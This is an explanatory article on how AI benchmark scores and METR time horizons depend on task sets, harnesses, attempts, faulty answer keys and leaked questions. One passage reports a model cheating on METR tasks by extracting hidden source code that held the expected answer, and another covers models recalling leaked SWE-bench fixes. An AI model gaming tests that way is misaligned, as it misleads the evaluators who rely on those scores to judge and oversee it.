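A company could accurately advertise this model as having a horizon of either 8 hours or 2 hours. The 2-hour figure, or an even shorter one, is more useful to someone who needs dependable results. People who can easily check the work and discard failures may care more about the model's 33 percent chance of completing a two-day job.

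### What an 8-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in an 8-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI can work unattended. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, so the model might finish an 8-hour task in an hour or two.

The 50 percent success rate is also an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

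A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would take one person 1,000 hours, but METR would count them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A typical long task, by METR's definition, is fixing a complicated program in which each repair uncovers a new fault.

The people METR timed were also new to each project. METR compares them to a freelancer or a new hire, and a regular employee who knows the code might finish an "8-hour task" much sooner. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do a day of that employee's work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a figure for software tasks doesn't apply to law or marketing.

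### The estimates of 2026

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added to its chart in February 2026, was 11 hours and 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent range as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The task set was nearly saturated. It has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. No task exceeded 30 hours, less than half the top of the range, so the data did little to constrain the upper limit.

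In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Counting runs like this as successes gave the model a much longer time horizon than counting them as failures.

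METR published a new version of the chart on November 20 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

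The figure of a working week is rough, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates, but it is still strong evidence of progress. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and a 40-hour week is 600 times as long. Even if that figure were five times too high, the horizon would have grown 120-fold.

### How much depends on METR's choices

The same model can have a different horizon when the tasks change. When METR introduced its larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent (METR, 2026). Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the larger set had measured human times.

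In March, METR (2026) examined how much its other choices mattered. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR attributes the drop to the large effect that a few tasks can have. Most of the difference came from a handful of tasks about optimising programs and AI models, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, which counts against contamination as the explanation.

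The horizons also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR recalculated the result as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent.

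The times people take to complete tasks add more uncertainty. METR calculated that 80 percent of individual attempts took between roughly a third and three times the task's true length. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30 percent, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

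Another correction has the opposite effect. METR's averages leave out people who failed, many of whom would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

The best defence of METR's chart comes from the same reanalysis, in which the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its fastest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

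### Whether an hour is an equal step

Hours are a natural unit for people, but METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount, which may not always be true. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This is a milder form of the problem with the mathematics test.

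This matters most for older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and has little effect on the estimates for 2026. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted a measure of the models' ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, it looked almost identical to METR's original chart, so the chart seems to track ability well even where the hours are inaccurate. But tasks longer than those in the old set could have their own flat or steep stretches, so the step from a day to a week may not be like earlier ones.

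The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of difficulty in other fields. METR found only a weak link between that time and AI success on questions about videos. A long video takes a long time to watch, even if the question about it is easy.

### Tidy tasks and everyday work

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own staff. The horizon at 80 percent success on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he derived from METR's chart for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long.

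Naam inferred those longer horizons, which METR did not measure, from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An error in that conversion would change the ratios. The 16 minutes also isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's working week, because METR's headline figures are for 50 percent success. In the example above, moving from 50 to 80 percent cut the horizon to a quarter.

Naam also responds to critics who point out that some of the tasks may have been impossible. An 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to this. Suppose that 10 percent of the tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80 percent overall, the model with the 8-hour horizon must succeed on 89 percent of the rest, and its 80 percent horizon drops from 2 hours to 1. If 19 percent are impossible, it must succeed on nearly 99 percent of the rest, and the horizon drops to about six minutes, although the model's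 ability hasn't changed in either case. A 33-fold gap could therefore come from a large difference in ability, a modest share of impossible tasks, or some of both.

The direction of the gap is clear. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later that their performance dropped substantially when it assessed their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check. OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

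METR has begun to test models on work that a program can't grade. For its November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, the best designs are improving. METR rated recent ones, including those of Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for that improvement yet.

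## How test conditions change a score

Just as METR's choices change its time horizons, a tester's choices of prompt, reasoning time, tools and number of attempts can give one model several different scores on the same questions, all of them accurate. Epoch AI's review of these choices shows that four common software packages for running GPQA Diamond all word the instructions differently, even though the test needs little more than a question and four options. Two of the four tell the model to think step by step. The packages' default temperatures, which control how random the model's answers are, range from 0 to 1.

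The prompt and temperature matter little on this test. Epoch AI varied both with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got averages between 74 and 80 percent. Chance alone can produce that spread on 198 questions. Other choices had larger effects, especially on tests of agents.

| What changed | Test | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, with GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Up to 11% |
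| Harness, with Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15% |
| Interface for sending requests, as reported by OpenAI | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3% |
| Interface for sending requests, as reported by MiniMax | tau-bench (serving simulated customers) | 23 points |

A model's score also depends on which company runs it. Many firms offer the same downloadable models on their own servers, and Epoch AI found that some returned empty answers, cut long ones short or rejected requests when busy. In one case the setting for reasoning effort never reached Amazon's service, so gpt-oss did equally well at "low", "medium" and "high". Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't normally do for its published scores, so a careful tester would lose fewer points. These faults were more common with newer models than with established ones, so an early independent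 test can make a new model look worse than it is.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without a memory

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest recent example of the harness's influence. It is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran every model in the same simple harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent.

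OpenAI investigated the low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI switched on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

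ARC Prize defended its approach by saying that a standard setup, without settings specific to one company, keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both with the standard setup and with one specific to OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort. The "adapter" in the table is a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

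| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

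Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points on the standard harness but by only about 3 points with the adapter. A tester who had used only one harness would have misjudged how much effort matters on the other. The maximum effort setting was the cheapest on both harnesses.

The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter and 70.3 percent on the standard harness, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 percent. But in ARC Prize's overall list, *Results*, Fable 5.2 has 97.72 percent and ranks behind GPT-6.2.

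Comparing scores from the two harnesses gives a misleading picture of progress. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which is still an eightfold increase within about two months.

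Letting a model use tools makes its score even less comparable with people's scores. A third harness let GPT-6 Astra run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. The human testers had no such aids, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### More than one attempt

Extra attempts raise a score even if everything else stays the same. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of at least one success, or pass@k, is

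1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the model has a 30 percent chance of success per attempt, it fails eight times in a row 5.8 percent of the time (0.7⁸), so its pass@8 is 94 percent.

When a model scores 30 percent on a whole test, the gain from extra attempts depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty for it. If the model has a 30 percent chance on every problem, eight attempts will again bring the score to 94 percent, but if it always solves 30 percent of the problems and never solves the others, the score will stay at 30 percent. Real tests fall in between. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once appeared to level off below 50 percent. Across all the models and runs Epoch AI had on file, that share was 57 percent.

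A pass@k score also carries over to real use only if someone can recognise the right answer among the k attempts. A programmer with good automatic checks can do that, as can a mathematician with proof-checking software. Other users need a rule for choosing an answer without knowing which one is correct.

OpenAI reported three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, which differed in how many answers o1 generated and how the final one was chosen. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74 percent, or 11.1 of the 15 problems. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 percent. When OpenAI generated 1,000 answers and had a separately trained scoring program pick the best, o1 reached 93 percent, or 13.9 problems. The announcement's opening sentence placed o1 "among the top 500 students in the US" based on the 13.9 score, but the announcement mentioned the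 1,000 answers only further down.

Voting works when wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 40 percent of attempts and its mistakes are spread over dozens of other answers. The right answer will nearly always win a vote of 64. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 45 percent of the time, that answer will usually win. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so many different mistakes are possible, while GPQA has only three wrong options per question. That may be why voting added 9 points to o1's AIME score but less than 1 point to its GPQA Diamond score (from 77.3 to 78.0 percent). Its score on the biology questions fell slightly. The earlier o1-preview was 4 points behind o1 on single attempts, but it gained 5 points from voting and finished about level with o1, at 78.3 percent.

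In the programming olympiad, the score depended heavily on how OpenAI chose which programs to submit. The specially trained version of o1 wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and OpenAI chose 50 to submit using the contest's public examples, tests the model had written and a trained scoring program. These earned 213 points, which put the model in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have earned 156 points on average.

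With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The model could write programs of gold-medal standard, but the selection method often failed to find them. With the extra submissions, the contest's own grading identified them instead. The result isn't equivalent to a gold medal, because no human contestant gets 10,000 submissions, but it shows what the model could have produced for someone with equally thorough tests.

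### o3 and FrontierMath

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2 percent. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said on the launch broadcast that the model got over 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computing power for each answer. The announcement also included a score of 10 percent or less, which received far less attention.

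OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested the released model on its own benchmark, FrontierMath, and published the results on April 18 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10 percent (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

Epoch AI suggested that the 15-point gap might have arisen because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch's statement, which mentions an earlier set of 180 problems and a later one of 290. If the later set contained the earlier one, the difference between the sets can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10 percent on 290 problems is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the original 180, the score on those 180 would be only 16 percent. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, which is about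 twice the margin of error for two tests of this size.

The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was "a different model tuned for chat/product use" and that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. OpenAI explained that it had tuned the released o3 for speed. The 25 percent may well have been an accurate score for the December model running with a great deal of computing power, but it was a poor guide to the product customers got four months later. The published figures don't show how much of the gap came from the change of model and how much from the settings.

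OpenAI had also paid for the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this became known only on the day o3 was announced. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI later wrote that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that was still being prepared. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

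OpenAI had access to the solutions, so it could have trained o3 on them or used the problems to guide the model's development. None of these accounts contains evidence that it did. If o3 had memorised the answers, the released version would probably have scored above 10 percent on a set that OpenAI could largely read, but this is weak evidence because the released version was a different model. Even if OpenAI never misused the problems, the late disclosure misled people who read about the record in December. They took FrontierMath for an independent test and had no way of knowing that the company with the top score owned the questions.

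In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of a revised FrontierMath. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier 10 percent that AI was weak at research-level mathematics would soon have been wrong.

### Publishing the best result

A company can also raise its published score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best. This works even if the versions are equally good. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and turns their votes into ratings. If chance typically moves a rating by 10 points, the highest rating among ten equally good versions will be on average about 15 points above the true level, and the highest among 27 about 20 points.

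In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and choose which results to make public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Meta then advertised the second-place rating of an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

Luck can't explain a drop of that size. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, so voters were judging a different model. New votes would have corrected a lucky rating, but the tuned model might have kept its high place. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged Llama 4 results, according to The Next Web. The problem did not affect every score equally, since Epoch AI's result for Maverick on GPQA Diamond was within the margin of error of Meta's.

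Published figures can change even after a launch. According to The Next Web, a *Fortune* reporter compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found five altered results. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2 to 2 percent and back. The FrontierMath score for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8 to 78 percent and then rose to 83. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for repeating tests under different conditions until the number improves.

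OpenAI told *Fortune* that most tests vary by a few points with the version of the model, the harness and the run. That could explain some of the changes, but hardly a drop of nearly ten points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that settings and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. Some edits also helped Anthropic's models, though The Next Web judged that most favoured Astra. The edits are better evidence of hasty record-keeping than of a plan to inflate scores. A note on what had changed, which Chen suggests, would have let readers judge for themselves.

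### Choosing the right setup

The right way to find out whether a model can do something at all is to give it the best tools and many attempts. One correct proof settles a mathematical question even if the model failed 999 times first. A weaker setup would be falsely reassuring about dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker can also try repeatedly and build a better harness. Someone who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 might have concluded that it could barely learn an unfamiliar game. Even with the best tools and many attempts, a score shows only the most that anyone has managed so far. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

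Someone deciding whether to buy or rely on a model needs the released version's score at the settings they will use, usually with a single attempt. For them, o1's 74 percent on the AIME was more useful than its 93 percent, because few customers could generate 1,000 answers to each problem, and they didn't have OpenAI's scoring program to pick the best one.

However, ordinary use sometimes involves more than the simplest setup. OpenAI argues that the two memory settings it used on ARC-AGI-3 are the ones it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. Outside developers can turn them on too. So GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent is probably closer to what a customer could get on such games than the 62.7 percent from the standard harness, which leaves out memory the model would normally have.

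The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, and Epoch AI recommends a common harness for that purpose. For measuring the best that AI can do, it recommends leading commercial products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It warns that tailoring a harness to each model risks fitting the harness to the test. But a common harness can also favour one model over another. For example, a harness without memory hurts a model trained to keep its reasoning between moves more than it hurts a model that takes good notes.

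Results that need a special setup can also be an early sign of what models will soon do without one. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's memory settings to reach 38.3 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on non-public games with the standard harness.

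## Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Even with the best harness, wrong answer keys, vague questions and overly strict graders can cause right answers to be marked wrong, which lowers a model's score. Leaked questions usually raise it, but either effect can reverse. For instance, a lax grader passes incomplete work, and a model that has memorised a wrong answer key gets credit for repeating it.

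The damage from faulty questions grows as models improve. Suppose that a share e of the questions are so faulty that no correct answer gets a mark, and that a model solves a share a of the sound ones. Its reported score is

a × (1 − e).

If 20 percent of the questions are faulty and models get no credit on them, a model that solves 5 percent of the sound questions scores 4 percent, and a model that solves 90 percent scores 72 percent. The faults lower the weak model's score by 1 point and the strong model's by 18.

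### FrontierMath, version 2

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, no model solved more than 2 percent of it, so faulty problems hardly affected the scores. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one in 20 problems.

That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set, and Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42 percent of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

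Many of the errors were apparently small slips, such as a lost minus sign, a count that was off by one, or a correct solution copied wrongly into the checking program. The newsletter post *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* lists these and reports that GPT-5.5 helped find many of them. The first reviewers may have missed so much because it is slow to check a problem that takes a specialist days to solve.

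Scores rose sharply on version 2. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's system of that name solved 23 of 48 problems (48 percent) in Tier 4, the hardest part of version 1. According to the newsletter, the system scored about 75.6 percent on version 2, which matches 31 of the 41 non-public problems. Removing seven problems could alone have raised the score to at most 56 percent (23 of 41). The other eight correct answers must have come from corrected problems or differences between runs. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on version 2, with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4.

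The errors may also help explain why all of Epoch AI's earlier runs together had solved only 57 percent of the problems. About 58 percent of the original problems needed no correction. The two figures are close partly by chance, since models could probably pass some of the faulty problems, but many of the problems no model had solved may have had wrong answers.

### Why the rankings barely moved

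Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked in a similar order on version 2. The formula above shows why. If 42 percent of the problems are impossible to pass, models that solve 90 and 60 percent of the sound ones will score 52 and 35 percent overall. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 17. A stable ranking is therefore not evidence that the scores are right.

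Rankings change when a fault hurts some models more than others. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) marked five models' answers to 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems with two graders, the benchmark's original one and the stronger GPT-5 mini. With the stronger grader, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place, while GPT-5's score hardly changed. Mathematicians then examined 100 of the GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. Excluding faulty problems, the original grader was wrong in 96.4 percent of these cases.

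### Physics answers marked wrong

The largest corrections so far come from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review six benchmarks in their own subfields. The questions in the first three rows of the table come from existing exercises and exams, while experts wrote those in the last three. The scores are GPT-5.6 Sol's averages over four attempts, except for the original CritPt score, which Artificial Analysis averaged over five.

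| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions kept | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Some of the grading errors were elementary. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. PHYBench's grader compares the form of two expressions and gave the answer zero.

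Other faults were in the questions. A PRISM-Physics item asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers three possible times, but gives neither the distance nor the speed. A CritPt problem asks for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

PHYBench also shows how a bad grader can distort a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol originally came last of the three leading models tested, 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the corrections it was slightly ahead.

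On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 percent on the 56 problems that experts audited, before they repaired any of them. Its original score on the full benchmark was 32.3 percent. Leaving out 14 problems can't explain the jump, because even if the model had failed all 14, its original score on the other 56 would have been only 40 percent. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Faulty grading is a likely cause, since PHYBench's grader rejected expressions that were equal to the correct answers. They could not confirm this because CritPt's official answers and the marks for individual questions are not public. The gap could also come from the reviewers' answers, which they worked out themselves, or from the tools used in the original tests, which may have been different.

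A separate audit supports the high score. Ansari and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4 percent after Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems.

The models still made real mistakes. In one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found the three numbers it needed, then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. Ansari and colleagues also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them. The corrected scores show, as the original scores did not, that leading models are very good at well-posed physics questions with known answers.

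### What an audit of failures misses

On the first four benchmarks in the table, the experts reviewed the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in a separate set of runs, according to the original graders. They blamed the question or answer key for 143 of these failures, the grader for 95, and the model for 12. They did not review the 252 questions that the model had passed.

This matters most for Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 98 of the 202 physics questions, and the experts discarded 86 of those as faulty. The model had already passed 104 of the 116 questions they kept. Discarding questions could account for the whole rise in its score. The original 47.3 percent is about 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If all of those were among the 116 questions kept, the model would score 82 percent on them with no change in grading.

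The corrected 78.7 percent therefore depends on whether the experts were right to discard the 86 questions. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 failures and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those cases, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled each dispute. If all 13 were discarded but should have counted as the model's mistakes, restoring them would lower the score to about 71 percent, still far above 47.3 percent.

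Reviewers who check only failed answers also miss undeserved passes, so their corrections can only raise a model's score. A model may pass this way because it made the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key, because it guessed correctly, or because a lax grader accepted an incomplete answer.

The other two benchmarks are better evidence because the experts reviewed every question they selected, whatever mark the model had received. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions on CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 on CritPt, and repaired nearly all of them instead of discarding them. Scores still rose by 26 points on CMT-Benchmark and 55 on CritPt, so the main finding, that these tests greatly understated the models' abilities, doesn't depend on the one-sided audits. However, reviewers could use AI tools, which might have nudged them towards a model's answer.

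#### Checking both sides

A two-sided audit would also review a random sample of passes, ideally without telling reviewers which answers had passed. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes a similar design for a test of 508 questions that models must turn into database queries. Reviewers checked the answer key for all 73 questions that looked suspect and for samples of the rest. They estimated that 17.5 percent of the whole key was faulty (range 12.2 to 22.8 percent). If they had checked only the suspect questions, the highest rate they could have found was 14.4 percent, with all 73 faulty.

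Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, used AI judges to assess whether models had derived their correct answers or reached them by shortcuts, such as guessing or trying out numbers. Depending on the model, between 8.2 and 44.1 percent of correct answers were classed as shortcuts. The AI judges agreed with human experts about 75 percent of the time and tended to miss shortcuts, so the true rates may be higher.

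Whether such a pass is undeserved depends on what it is meant to show. One problem asks for six consecutive primes, given their 32-digit product. The model estimated their size from the sixth root of the product and tested numbers nearby. This is a sensible method, but Ren and colleagues counted it as a shortcut because it avoided the number theory the problem was meant to test. The answer is good evidence that the model can solve such a problem, but weaker evidence that it can carry out the intended derivation.

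### Why hard tests collect errors

Humanity's Last Exam has faults outside physics too. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human experts and AI to review the exam's chemistry and biology questions. About 29 percent had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

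Phan and colleagues, who created the exam, later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of its answers overall and with about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. These rates depend on how many experts must object and whether a misleading answer counts as an error. All are high enough to matter once models score well.

The exam's selection method made such errors more likely because it kept questions that leading models failed, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the 70,000 attempted questions had wrong answer keys, and the models failed all 3,500 of them. They would then make up 27 percent of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers, so the exam would have a higher share of faulty questions unless the reviewers caught them.

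### Leaked fixes in SWE-bench

Programming benchmarks have had both problems at once. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 bugs from public software projects, and automatic tests check each fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and remove the flawed ones.

SWE-bench Verified still contained many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks, 27.6 percent of the set, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In one, the automatic tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mention, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

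The 82 tasks are 16 percent of the whole set. If none of them could be passed, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. The 16 percent is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 could solve reliably.

Some models did pass tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, equivalent to 6 points on the whole test. In one case, the automatic tests required an "edit_only" setting that the instructions didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A right answer to an unanswerable question is one of the clearest signs of a leak. Ballon and colleagues found another example, in which GPT-5 correctly answered a question about which numbers appeared on a competition's question sheets without having the sheets,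 though it could have been a lucky guess.

OpenAI then tested for leaks directly by using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

This proves that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, but not how much that raised their scores. A model that reproduces a memorized fix might have been able to work it out anyway. OpenAI went further and concluded that gains on the test no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability. The evidence is strong enough to justify distrusting small gains near the top of the scale, but it doesn't show that the earlier, much larger gains came from memorization.

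#### The replacement

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose leaks seemed rarer and less severe. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then audited that test too and, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while another by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an independent audit of the full set in which 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

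If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. The best model's score of 80.3 percent means it passed 587 tasks, so at least 75 of those must have been broken. Weak automatic tests are one explanation. The engineers found that 9.4 percent of all the tasks had tests that would accept an incomplete repair, a fault that raises scores.

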